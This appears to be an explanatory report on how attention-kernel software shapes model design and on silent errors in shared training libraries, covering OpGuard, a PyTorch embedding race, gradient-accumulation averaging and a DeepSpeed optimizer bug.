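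Zhipu made its choice mainly for quality and was willing to write software to support it. It adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, starting with the kernels. But every design in these tests started from a model already trained with full attention. That probably favours designs that behave much like full attention, so the results don't show how well a linear-attention model would perform if trained from scratch.

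MiniMax soon abandoned full attention again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, including Sun, 2026) describes the design of M3. For each group of query heads, a small scoring component picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the main attention uses only those blocks. In a model with 109 billion parameters, this design matched full attention on benchmarks and cut the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens.

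A kernel that processed one query at a time would have wasted much of that saving, because it would keep fetching different blocks from main memory and do little arithmetic with each. MiniMax's kernel instead takes one block at a time and gathers all the queries that chose it. A query's 16 partial results then come from different parts of the GPU, so another kernel combines them, using the same kind of rescaling as FlashAttention. Lai and colleagues also wrote a routine for choosing the blocks, which was 5.1 times as fast as PyTorch's in one test at 128,000 tokens. Overall, reading a million-token prompt was 14.2 times as fast as with full attention, and generating text was 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax published the inference kernel.

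Even a lab that can write any kernel it wants has reasons to prefer designs that need less new code. Lai and colleagues kept softmax attention to "maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure", and set the block size and the number of blocks to suit their kernel. Hardware also affects design details at other labs. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in V3 to suit NVIDIA's H800. Zhipu used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduces the computation needed to generate text on other chips.

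### What FlexAttention can and cannot do

PyTorch addresses the software lottery by generating kernels automatically. In FlexAttention, a researcher writes a short function that takes an attention score and the positions of the two tokens and returns a new score. For ALiBi, the function subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between the tokens. With a slope of 0.5, this lowers the score of a token ten places back by 5. PyTorch's compiler inserts the function into a FlashAttention-style kernel and also generates the backward pass.

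A second function specifies which tokens can attend to which. FlexAttention uses it to sort the tiles into those it can skip, those it must compute in full and those where it has to check individual pairs of tokens. This saves time because checking every pair would slow the kernel by 15 to 20%.

More than a thousand software projects use the tool, but its kernels have fallen behind hand-written ones in speed. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that on Hopper chips the tool first ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed and later at only about 60%, because FlashAttention-3 improved faster. If attention takes 30% of a training step, a kernel at 60% of the speed makes the whole step 20% longer. That is acceptable in an experiment but expensive in a large training run, so experts often rewrote successful designs by hand. PyTorch's developers admitted that they had moved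 the burden of writing fast kernels from researchers to engineers.

The gap was even wider on Blackwell, so the PyTorch team worked with FlashAttention's developers to let FlexAttention insert its functions directly into FlashAttention-4. This made FlexAttention 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as before on workloads limited by computation. The new version has some limitations. For example, it can't train a table of learned adjustments to the attention scores, and on Blackwell it can skip work only in blocks of at least 256 by 128 tokens.

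In both versions, FlexAttention still works only for designs that compute scores and apply a softmax. Designs that depart further from standard attention therefore need more new software.

| Change to attention | Examples | Software needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust or mask the scores | ALiBi, sliding windows | a few lines in FlexAttention |
| Select tokens or blocks before the softmax | MiniMax M3, GLM-5 | a selection kernel, an adapted attention kernel and serving support |
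| Replace the softmax | Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear | new training and serving kernels, and a different kind of cache |

FlexAttention would now make ALiBi easy to try, but it would not have solved MiniMax's problems with linear attention. Designs in the middle row can still use FlashAttention's mathematics. For example, *Velox* (2026) describes a kernel for video models that computes attention over only selected blocks but keeps FlashAttention's running maximum, sum and output.

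### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can now do much of this work. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at NVIDIA in which a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 improved an attention kernel for seven days without human help. The agent had programming guides, chip documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4, and could test each attempt for correctness and speed. It tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The best were up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than the attention kernel in NVIDIA's own cuDNN library, although without a causal mask there was no clear difference on shorter texts. The agent then took another 30 minutes to adapt the result to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values.

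The most relevant result for the lottery argument is on Gated DeltaNet, a less popular design that uses linear attention. The agent's kernel for it was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in Flash Linear Attention, a widely used public library. By contrast, the kernels for ordinary attention were already close to the chip's limits. This difference suggests that engineers had put far more effort into the popular design, as the argument predicts. Some earlier speed comparisons may therefore have made linear attention look worse than it is. The result also suggests that an agent can supply much of the missing effort at little cost.

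People are also still improving the standard kernels. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), from Meta and Colfax Research, describes a kernel that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, though 1.5% slower in the forward pass with a causal mask. NVIDIA has added several of FlashAttention-4's techniques to cuDNN.

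The NVIDIA experiment doesn't settle the matter. For ordinary attention, Chen and colleagues measured only the forward pass, but training also needs a fast backward pass. The agent started from some of the best public code, and a completely new design may have no comparable code to start from. But Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and speed is a good target for an agent because a program can measure it. An agent can't test as quickly whether a design harms reasoning in a large model, which was Sun's biggest worry about linear attention.

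### Which labs the argument still binds

The first two steps of the argument apply to every lab, since nobody can train a large model on slow code. The third no longer applies to labs that can write the missing kernels. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have all trained large models with attention that standard kernels did not support. A few months of engineering costs little compared with a large training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their current attention designs, but they have at least as many engineers and can adapt their own serving systems. For labs like these, kernels affect the cost and details of a design more than whether it is possible.

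The argument is stronger for companies that start from someone else's model. Writer could not have changed the attention in Palmyra x6 without further training to adapt the weights, and its customers need a serving engine that supports Zhipu's design. When DeepSeek publishes a design with fast kernels, it frees other labs from depending on full attention, but it also gives that design an advantage over rival designs released without code.

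University groups are in between. They can use FlexAttention to test a new mask or scoring rule, and a coding agent may now help with more radical ideas. Testing a design in a large model is harder for them, but it matters because weaknesses such as the one in MiniMax's mixed models may not appear in small ones. Labs without recent NVIDIA GPUs also face the original hardware lottery, since many of the fastest public kernels will not run on their chips.

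## Silent errors in shared libraries and how they are found

A silent error is a wrong computation that produces no crash or error message. The first sign of trouble may be a model that learns less well than it should. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, gives an example from a small two-layer model trained on a MacBook. The loss stopped falling too early, and Simon spent days adjusting settings and rewriting code before noticing that one layer was not learning. Its gradients were normal, and plain gradient descent updated its weights, but Adam left them unchanged. Adam's running average of squared gradients for that layer was zero, which should be impossible when the gradients are not zero.

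The cause was how PyTorch stored the weights. PyTorch can transpose a matrix, turning its rows into columns, by reading the numbers in a different order instead of moving them in memory. Engineers call such a matrix non-contiguous. Simon had set the frozen layer's starting weights to the transpose of the other layer's, so both the weights and Adam's averages were non-contiguous. On Apple's GPUs, two PyTorch operations computed the right values for non-contiguous tensors but wrote them to a temporary buffer instead of the tensor itself. PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations. As of version 2.10, the functions that fill a tensor with random numbers still had the same fault on macOS versions before 15.

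### Crashes, rounding differences and faulty chips

Some errors are silent at first and crash the program later. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one at ByteDance, in a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A chip flipped a single bit, which sent a token to the wrong group of experts. About 30 operations later, the program stopped because two tensors had different shapes. The crash seemed unrelated to the choice of expert, and engineers needed 14 days to find the cause.

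Rounding differences are not errors, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases and platforms. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reported that some models no longer gave the same results every time after an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12. The user traced this to a new kernel for the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry. A PyTorch developer replied that the library guarantees repeatable results only when users turn on its deterministic mode.

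The size of a numerical difference isn't enough to tell whether it is a rounding difference or a silent error. If a kernel loses one token's gradient, the result is wrong, but the missing number may be smaller than the rounding error in a large sum. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw scores but serious in the loss.

A faulty chip can also occasionally give wrong results without warning, even when the code is correct. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and they usually test for it by repeating the operation with the same input on another chip. During training, ByteDance found 21 faulty machines that had all passed the manufacturers' health checks. These faults affect only the jobs that run on the bad chip, whereas a bug in a public library can affect everyone who runs that code.

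### Why the loss curve hides errors

Engineers usually judge a training run by its loss and its gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. Both combine the results of a huge number of operations, so an error in a few of them can go unnoticed. Each batch in the original Megatron-LM experiments had 524,288 tokens. If a bug raised the loss on one token by 5, the average loss for the batch would rise by about 0.00001, thousands of times less than the normal change from one batch to the next.

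The error also spreads before anyone can see it. Once the optimizer applies a wrong gradient, the next forward pass uses the altered weight, and every later layer receives slightly different numbers. By the time the curve visibly changes, most of the chips may hold values that differ from a correct run's, and the curve doesn't show where the difference began.

Many teams compare the suspect run with an older one they trust. This comparison can mislead, because rounding can make two correct runs drift apart, and the loss curves can look identical even when one run has a bug. The reported loss can also be wrong when the training itself is correct, as in the AuroraGPT bug.

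### What studies of reported bugs found

Four studies have classified bugs from the public records of shared libraries. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, another distributed training library. It uses issues that developers had labelled as bugs, closed and linked to a fix. Two researchers classified each bug by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Hugging Face's Transformers.

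Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, started from code changes instead. They collected 6,204 commits made to Transformers and vLLM in 2024, searched the commit messages for words such as "fix" and "error", and checked the results by hand. Rongon, Cao and Zhang, in *A Study of Data-Path Bugs in PyTorch*, covered only the parts of PyTorch that store, allocate and load data. The 3,089 closed issues they studied include questions and requests as well as bugs.

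| Study | Sample | Main shares |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 308 bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI, 9 in Megatron-LM | crashes, wrong behaviour and failed builds were the most common symptoms; 48% of fixes changed ten lines or fewer |
| Jiang and colleagues | 313 bug fixes: 230 in Transformers, 83 in vLLM | crashes 57% and 47%; wrong results 37% and 43% |
| Gao and colleagues | 300 issues with fixes | misuse of programming interfaces 20%; configuration errors 18%; general coding errors 16% |
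| Rongon and colleagues | 3,089 issues, of which 101 were bugs and 73 had fixes to study | among memory bugs, crashes 47%, silent wrong results 33%, other runtime errors 21% |

Some of the silent errors could easily have ruined a training run. A loader in Colossal-AI kept giving the model the same prompts. In DeepSpeed, two steps ran in the wrong order, so the optimizer used a default learning rate instead of the scheduled one. vLLM could generate wrong text when the maximum length was not a multiple of its cache block size. Jiang and colleagues also mention a gradient accumulation error that remained in several libraries for years.

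All these counts heavily overrepresent crashes, because users notice nearly every crash but may never notice a silent error. Suppose a library's records contain 54 crashes and 38 wrong results, roughly the proportions per hundred bugs in the sample from Transformers and vLLM. If users report 90% of crashes but only 30% of wrong results, the library actually had 60 crashes and about 127 wrong results. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Wrong results also include mistakes that are obvious to users, so the studies' counts are not a reliable measure of silent errors and could be too high or too low.

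Labelling practices also affect the counts. The study could only count bugs with a public label and a linked fix, and NVIDIA was not yet developing all of Megatron Core in public, so the count of nine bugs in Megatron-LM probably doesn't mean it is far more reliable than DeepSpeed. The PyTorch percentages correspond to just 43 memory bugs, 14 of them silent.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 7,748 test functions from Transformers and vLLM, and ran the libraries' tests to see whether they would have caught the bugs. The tests missed most of them. In 42% of the missed cases the tests lacked the necessary inputs, in 32% they lacked the code to exercise the faulty part, and in 26% their checks were too weak to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. About 40% of all the tests compare the output with an answer that a developer supplied. If the developer got that answer by running the library,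 the test won't catch any error that was already in the library's output.

Finding a bug is often much harder than fixing it. Yu and colleagues describe a bug that made DeepSpeed give different answers to the same input, and attribute it to inconsistencies in how the code handled token positions and merged operations. Zhou and colleagues later examined the same report and found a more specific cause: the kernel used an incorrect offset when it took its share of a block of memory.

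### The race in PyTorch's embedding kernel

The best-documented silent error in shared training code occurred at ByteDance, which was training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, a problem with the gradient norm triggered an automatic alert. Experts spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and replacing kernels, but made no progress.

The cause was a race in the PyTorch kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table. In a race, the result depends on which of several simultaneous threads finishes first. Suppose two positions in a batch contain the same token, and their gradients for one number in that token's row are 0.2 and 0.3, which should add up to 0.5. If two threads read the old total of 0 before either writes a new one, the first writes 0.2 and the second replaces it with 0.3, so the first gradient is lost even though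 each thread added correctly.

ByteDance's race altered only a few numbers, and only for rare combinations of tokens. A diagram by Zhou and colleagues shows that PyTorch chose the faulty kernel for inputs of at most 3,072 tokens. They reconstructed what happened:

1. In the backward pass of step 3,080, one GPU computed a few wrong gradients. The loss and gradient norm for that step still exactly matched those of a correct run.
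2. The optimizer used the wrong gradients to update that GPU's part of the embedding table.
3. In step 3,081, the forward pass read the altered weights. The loss, which was around 4.5, differed from the correct value by 0.00001, and the gradient norm by less than 0.000002.
4. Tensor parallelism passed the error to the other GPUs in the group, and later layers carried it further.

The mistake was in the backward pass, but the engineers had concentrated on the forward pass that followed it, where they first saw symptoms. Repeating the run did not help much because the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. In a later run, the same bug appeared around step 1,535.

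Zhou and colleagues trace the race to a 2018 change meant to make PyTorch's embedding code more efficient, so the bug was about seven years old when they found it. They describe the kernel as still in active use and do not mention a fix. The new kernel in the forum thread performs the same operation for certain input shapes, but neither the user nor the developer mentions this race. It is therefore unclear whether PyTorch has fixed the old kernel. A user whose inputs are always longer than 3,072 tokens may never have run it, which could help explain why the bug lasted so long.

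*Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a race in recent code for NVIDIA's Hopper and later GPUs. These chips can copy new data into their fast memory while threads continue computing. Before requesting the next copy, the threads must execute an instruction called a fence, or the new data may overwrite numbers that they are still reading. PyTorch developers found that some of their kernels lacked the fence and occasionally gave wrong outputs. They then fixed the same mistake in FBGEMM and torchao, two public libraries that supply kernels to PyTorch users. NVIDIA's tool for detecting races had missed it. Most kernels for matrix multiplication were safe because they use a different, better-known kind of fence.

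### How OpGuard compares two runs

The University of Michigan and ByteDance built OpGuard to find the first operation at which two training runs differ. It checks whether their results are bitwise identical, so engineers don't have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

First, engineers choose a reference run. This can be the same code run a second time, an older version, the same version with one setting changed, or a different framework that implements the same model. The reference run and the run being tested start from the same saved weights.

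OpGuard then removes variation that its developers consider harmless by fixing the random numbers, the order of the training data, the choice of kernels from standard libraries and the order in which chips add up their gradients. Both runs therefore round totals in the same way. OpGuard does not control thread timing, because its developers believe that a correct kernel should give the same result whatever the timing.

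A short trial of each run identifies operations that both runs perform, such as an attention block or a normalization layer. The code inside these operations can differ, as long as both versions end with a tensor that has the same meaning. For example, one framework may use three kernels where another has merged them into one.

Saving every tensor would slow training about 3,000-fold, so OpGuard reduces each one to a 32-bit fingerprint using an operation called XOR. The fingerprint has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the tensor's 32-bit words have a 1. For example, if words had only four bits, a tensor made up of 0110, 1011 and 0001 would have the fingerprint 1100. If a bug changed the second word to 1010, the fingerprint would become 1101. Changing a single bit always changes the fingerprint, and the chance that random damage leaves it the same is about one in 4.3 billion.

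Finally, OpGuard lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that occur in a slightly different order or in only one run. It reports the first pair of matched operations whose fingerprints differ. In the embedding case, an early version did not cover kernels in the backward pass, so it reported the next operation that read the damaged table. From there, engineers found the kernel responsible with two more tests.

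Exact comparison was important. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system and counted how many of 20 bugs it still located precisely. The number fell to 7 when they stopped controlling harmless variation and ignored differences below 0.001, and to 14 when they replaced the XOR fingerprint with an ordinary sum, because a small error can vanish in the rounding of a large sum.

### What OpGuard found and what it costs

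All 20 of those bugs came from real failures at ByteDance that engineers had failed to solve by simpler means. The choice of reference run depended on the kind of fault.

| Reference run | Cases | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| the same code again | 9 | the race in the embedding kernel |
| one setting changed | 5 | a missing transpose in code that recomputes activations |
| an earlier version | 2 | a kernel that assumed its input was contiguous |
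| another framework | 4 | a padding token whose embedding should have been zero |

For 11 cases with good records, finding the cause by hand took between four hours and 14 days, with a median of four days. With OpGuard, it took between 5 and 30 minutes, with a median of five. The OpGuard times are engineers' rough estimates and cover only reading its report and confirming the cause. They exclude rerunning the training job, so the real saving is smaller than the difference between these figures.

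The 20 cases are also mixed. Two were hardware faults. In another, two groups of machines added gradients in different orders, causing a rounding difference that many engineers would accept. One more came from a deterministic setting that someone had left off. On this point OpGuard is stricter than PyTorch, whose developers allow kernels to vary unless the user asks for repeatable results. The embedding race is the only case that the paper traces to a specific change in public code, though another involved a FlashAttention kernel whose results varied. The collection is therefore much better evidence of how errors hide than of how often they come from upstream.

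Zhou and colleagues tested OpGuard more directly on shared libraries, using ten public bug reports from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and Transformers. OpGuard located the first wrong operation in eight. Four of these had been unresolved for a long time, and the public discussion had settled on wrong or incomplete explanations. In one Megatron-LM case, the loss changed with the number of GPUs that shared each layer because of padding in the vocabulary table.

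OpGuard did not work as well on the other two reports. In one, a new library version prepared the token positions incorrectly before the model ran, so the first operation OpGuard could compare already had bad input. In the other, DeepSpeed performed an extra step while setting up the optimizer.

OpGuard's cost depends on how much it checks. ByteDance tested it on jobs of up to 512 chips:

| Mode | What it checks | Training time compared with normal |
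|---|---|---|
| hardware monitoring | selected communication between chips | at most 1% longer |
| standard debugging | all operations except a few trusted kinds | 25% to 45% longer |
| full debugging | every operation | about 80% to 95% longer |

Only the first mode has low enough overhead to leave on, and it is meant to find faulty machines. Engineers use the other two after they suspect a problem. When they first apply OpGuard to a new model, they also have to filter out typically two to ten false alarms, such as differences in unused padding. Each false alarm takes two or three minutes to confirm.

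### What other methods can and cannot detect

TTrace, from 2025, also compares the tensors inside two runs, but it uses a single-device version of the model as the trusted reference and ignores differences below a threshold. TrainCheck, by a team that included two of OpGuard's developers, learns rules that training should obey and checks for violations. Before training starts, TrainVerify tries to prove that a plan for splitting the model across chips is mathematically equivalent to the unsplit model.

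| Method | Needs | Cannot detect or locate |
|---|---|---|
| TTrace | a trusted reference | errors below its threshold; races that stop when it slows the program |
| TrainCheck | rules learned from training | errors that break none of its rules; the exact source of a violation |
| TrainVerify | a description of the model and the plan | mistakes in kernels, communication code or hardware |
| OpGuard | two comparable runs | errors that are the same in both runs; errors before the first comparable operation |

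Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on their 20 production cases. Only four could run on a single GPU, so for the rest they gave TTrace a reference that used several devices. TTrace flagged 11 cases, but on average it narrowed the fault only to a region of about seven model components and 46 kernels. It missed the smallest errors and those that appeared only intermittently. The comparison probably favoured OpGuard, because Zhou and colleagues developed it and had already solved these cases with it.

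Most large models are too big for a single-device reference run. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, was already too big in 2022. Its training state takes up 2.8 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, while each of its GPUs had 80 GB. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers trained it for three and a half months on 384 GPUs, using Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed together. Each day that a silent error went unnoticed in that run would have affected more than 9,000 GPU-hours. Engineers can instead check a smaller model with the same code, but a bug that depends on size or on a rare input may not appear there.

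TrainCheck does not need a second run, so it is suited to catching errors that nobody suspects yet. For example, a rule that every weight should change when its gradient is not zero would have exposed Simon's frozen layer after one step. The embedding race would be harder to catch this way, because the affected weights still changed, but by the wrong amount. Rules learned from runs that already contain a bug may also fail to flag its effects.

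TrainVerify could catch a mistake such as splitting a layer's first matrix by rows without the extra sum. Its proofs cover every possible input, which testing cannot do, but they apply only to the plan. In ByteDance's run, the plan for dividing the embedding table could have been correct even though the kernel that carried it out lost gradients.

OpGuard's fingerprints can miss some errors. Swapping two rows of a tensor leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and two identical errors can cancel each other out. Zhou and colleagues say this has rarely mattered in practice. Timing is a bigger problem for any tool that looks for races. When the researchers replaced OpGuard's recorder with one that made the chips wait for each other, four of the 20 bugs stopped occurring. Repeating a job on fewer machines can also hide a bug. One failure on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512, because the smaller job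 happened to leave out the faulty machine.

OpGuard can't detect a mistake that both runs make in the same way, which is its most important limitation for shared software. Repeating the same code exposed the embedding race because the race damaged different numbers each time. If the kernel had always dropped the same gradient, the two runs would have matched. Finding such an error requires comparison with a reference that does not use the faulty code. ByteDance could make this kind of comparison because it has several training frameworks, and in four of the 20 cases its engineers compared two that differed by more than 10,000 lines. A team with only one framework would first have to build or borrow another.

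## Whether one bug can affect many labs' models at once

ByteDance is the only company known to have traced a failed run to the seven-year-old race in PyTorch's embedding kernel, although anyone who trains with PyTorch may have had the same code installed. For one bug to affect several labs' models at once, five things have to be true:

1. Several labs run the same faulty code.
2. Their tests miss the fault.
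3. Their data and settings trigger it.
4. It reaches a finished or deployed model before anyone repairs it.
5. The effect is large enough to matter, and similar from one model to the next.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a faulty part. If a power station has two emergency pumps with valves from the same defective batch, the second pump is a much poorer safeguard than it seems. Nuclear engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction of each system's probability of failure, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the systems at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that system.

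Suppose, for illustration, that each of two labs has a 0.05 probability of releasing a model with a serious software fault, and that beta, the shared fraction of this risk, is 0.2. The probability of a shared fault is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and each lab has a 0.04 probability of a fault of its own. Both labs release a faulty model if the shared fault occurs, or if each has its own fault, which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The total is about 0.0116, ignoring the tiny overlap between the two cases. If the labs' risks were independent, the probability of both releasing a faulty model would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so sharing a fifth of the risk makes a double failure more than four times as likely.

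The table repeats the calculation with other invented values of beta.

| Beta | Both of two labs fail | All of five labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.02 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0116 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 0.0250 |

With five labs, nearly all the risk of a joint failure comes from the shared part, even when beta is only 0.02.

The model assumes that a shared fault affects every lab, so it fits poorly when labs use different versions, forks and settings. Nuclear engineers can estimate beta from decades of equipment records, but AI labs publish no comparable records. A bug in shared code adds to beta only if it meets all five conditions at more than one lab, so beta is not the proportion of code that labs have in common.

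### Gradient accumulation and the average of averages

The best-known candidate is an error in gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several micro-batches before each update. Gradient accumulation should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, October 2024) showed that in many libraries it did not. The Hans run Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning existing models.

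The loss for a batch is normally the average over all its tokens. The faulty code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The correct average is (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) ÷ 100 = 2.2, but the faulty code computes (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.

| Method | Weight of each token in the short micro-batch | Weight of each token in the long micro-batch | Loss |
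|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/100 | 1/100 | 2.2 |
| Faulty | 1/20 | 1/180 | 3.0 |

Each token in the short micro-batch counts five times as much, and each token in the long one a little over half as much, as it should. The same wrong weights carry over to the gradients, so the model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

Daniel and Michael Han always used 16 passages per update but varied the size of the micro-batches from 1 passage to 16. The more micro-batches they used, the higher the loss. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the averaging was at fault. Many people had blamed rounding, but other researchers had already found that accumulating the gradients in 32 bits didn't help.

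They then compared the trained weights with those from a run that processed all 16 passages at once. For speed, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The distance between the two sets of weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased, and they attributed 0.0068 to rounding. The error therefore changes a model, but these distances don't measure whether it makes the model worse.

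The faulty loss isn't always too high, either. Their proof that it always is assumes that every passage has the same total loss, whatever its length. If we swap the mean losses in the example, so that the long micro-batch has the higher one, the correct loss is 3.8, but the faulty code still computes 3.0.

### Which libraries had the error

Daniel Han, writing on Reddit as danielhanchen (2024), said that most training programs had calculated gradient accumulation incorrectly. He and Michael Han credit a developer named Zhaofeng with first reporting the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in 2024. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in three more libraries.

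| Library | Status of the averaging error |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Transformers | repaired in October 2024 |
| Unsloth | repaired in October 2024 |
| ByteDance's verl | repaired in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF | still present in April 2026; Limozin and colleagues submitted a repair |
| Llama-Factory | still present in April 2026 |

The repairs took so long partly because each library has its own training code. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on *Bugs in LLM Training* pointed out that Transformers also keeps separate code for each model, so developers had to repair each model's code.

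The repaired code also caused some problems. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported that the loss was much larger with gradient accumulation than without it. Another user found that the development version no longer inflated the loss. Engineers who write their own loss function still have to include the number of items in the whole batch, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* instructs, because that number cannot be calculated from a single micro-batch.

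### Why most pretraining escapes the error

Limozin and colleagues explain that the faulty method came from pretraining code, where it was correct, and became wrong when developers reused it for fine-tuning. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, usually packs documents into passages of equal length, so the average of averages equals the correct loss. If each micro-batch in the example had 50 tokens, both would be 3.0. Fine-tuning examples vary in length, and the loss normally counts only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Micro-batches therefore almost always have different numbers of counted tokens, and the error affects nearly every training step.

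Most pretraining runs use packed passages, so Daniel and Michael Han overstated the error's reach when they said it harmed everyone's pretraining as well as fine-tuning. But they were right that avoiding gradient accumulation doesn't prevent the problem. With data parallelism, each chip may average the loss over its own tokens before the chips average their results, which produces the same distortion.

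Tests could miss the error because a developer who checks gradient accumulation with passages of the same length will get a perfect match. The exact-match test that Argonne National Laboratory (2026) runs on AuroraGPT's code would also miss it if the stored baseline already contained the error.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user who had studied the code for a day and a half asked whether averaging was "plain wrong". Someone replied that it was the natural extension of a loss that is already an average. That is true only when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens counted in the loss.

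### Whether the weighting was a legitimate choice

A commenter in the Hacker News thread called the old behaviour a feature because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fixed code gives every token equal weight. Another replied that weighting tokens equally is clearly justified because it trains the model to make the whole dataset as probable as possible. Daniel Han answered that training without gradient accumulation had always weighted tokens equally, so the fix only made training with gradient accumulation match it.

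The faulty code also didn't give examples equal weight unless each micro-batch held a single example. Suppose it processes four examples, with 10, 10, 90 and 90 tokens, two at a time. If each micro-batch gets one short and one long example, both micro-batches have 100 tokens, and every token counts equally. If the two short examples are together, each of their tokens counts nine times as much as a token in the long ones. The weighting therefore depends on how the data was shuffled and how many examples fit in the chip's memory, neither of which is a good reason to weight some tokens more than others.

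Weighting by example can still be reasonable when engineers choose it deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as one of several options in reinforcement learning and illustrates the difference with two answers. The first has 5 tokens with a total loss of 14, and the second has 10 tokens with a total loss of 19. Averaging within each answer first gives (2.8 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 2.35, while averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2. The choice can change how a model writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in this line of code, where one drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. Deliberate weighting by example gives the same result however the software divides the batch, whereas the faulty code's result depended on that division.

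### How much harm the averaging error did

Jiang and colleagues wrote that incorrect gradient accumulation had silently compromised the training of "countless models", but they did not measure the harm. The error was in popular libraries for at least three years, so it almost certainly affected many finished models. Small teams probably fine-tuned most of these, because the largest labs tend to have their own training code.

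At least one well-known lab, the Allen Institute for AI, ran into this problem while building Tülu 3, a set of openly documented fine-tuned models. Its engineers traced it to the way Transformers combined losses. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that changing the number of micro-batches could greatly affect performance. The engineers switched to summing token losses instead of averaging them, which gives every token equal weight and generally produced better models in their early tests.

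The effect appears modest in the best-controlled measurements. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions, repeating each configuration three times. Correcting only the averaging error raised the average score on six tests from 48.3 to 49.1, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026), Daniel Han credits the fix with improving accuracy by 1–3%, but other training runs may not gain as much.

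The same faulty line could also do very different amounts of damage at different labs, depending on how much their micro-batches differ in token count. With micro-batches of 10 and 90 tokens, each token in the shorter one counts five times as much as it should, but with 45 and 55 tokens, it counts only 11% too much. A lab that packs its fine-tuning examples into blocks with equal numbers of answer tokens would have no damage.

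### Two errors in DeepSpeed

Another bug, introduced into DeepSpeed in September 2024, did more damage. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping Adam's running averages in the computer's ordinary memory and updating the weights on the CPU. The bug caused gradients to be copied there after the first micro-batch of each step but not after the later ones. With eight micro-batches, the optimizer used only an eighth of the batch.

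Any library that used DeepSpeed in this way, including OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL, inherited the fault. Limozin and colleagues measured its effect in OpenRLHF and compared the results with those from verl, which does not use DeepSpeed.

| Software | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with only the averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with only the optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
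| OpenRLHF with both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer alone added about five points, far more than the normal variation between runs. The faulty version also reported much smaller gradient norms than verl, so engineers could have spotted the problem by running the same job in both.

The bug affected published research. Several groups proposed methods that mix fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and reported that these did better than the usual approach of doing one after the other. They ran their new methods in verl, but at least one group, which developed a method called LUFFY, ran the ordinary fine-tuning in OpenRLHF with the faulty optimizer. Another group used Llama-Factory for the ordinary fine-tuning but has not released its settings. A third took its comparison figures from the LUFFY paper, so its results include the error even though it didn't run the faulty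 code. In a fourth paper, the baseline was weak because of poorly chosen training settings rather than the bug.

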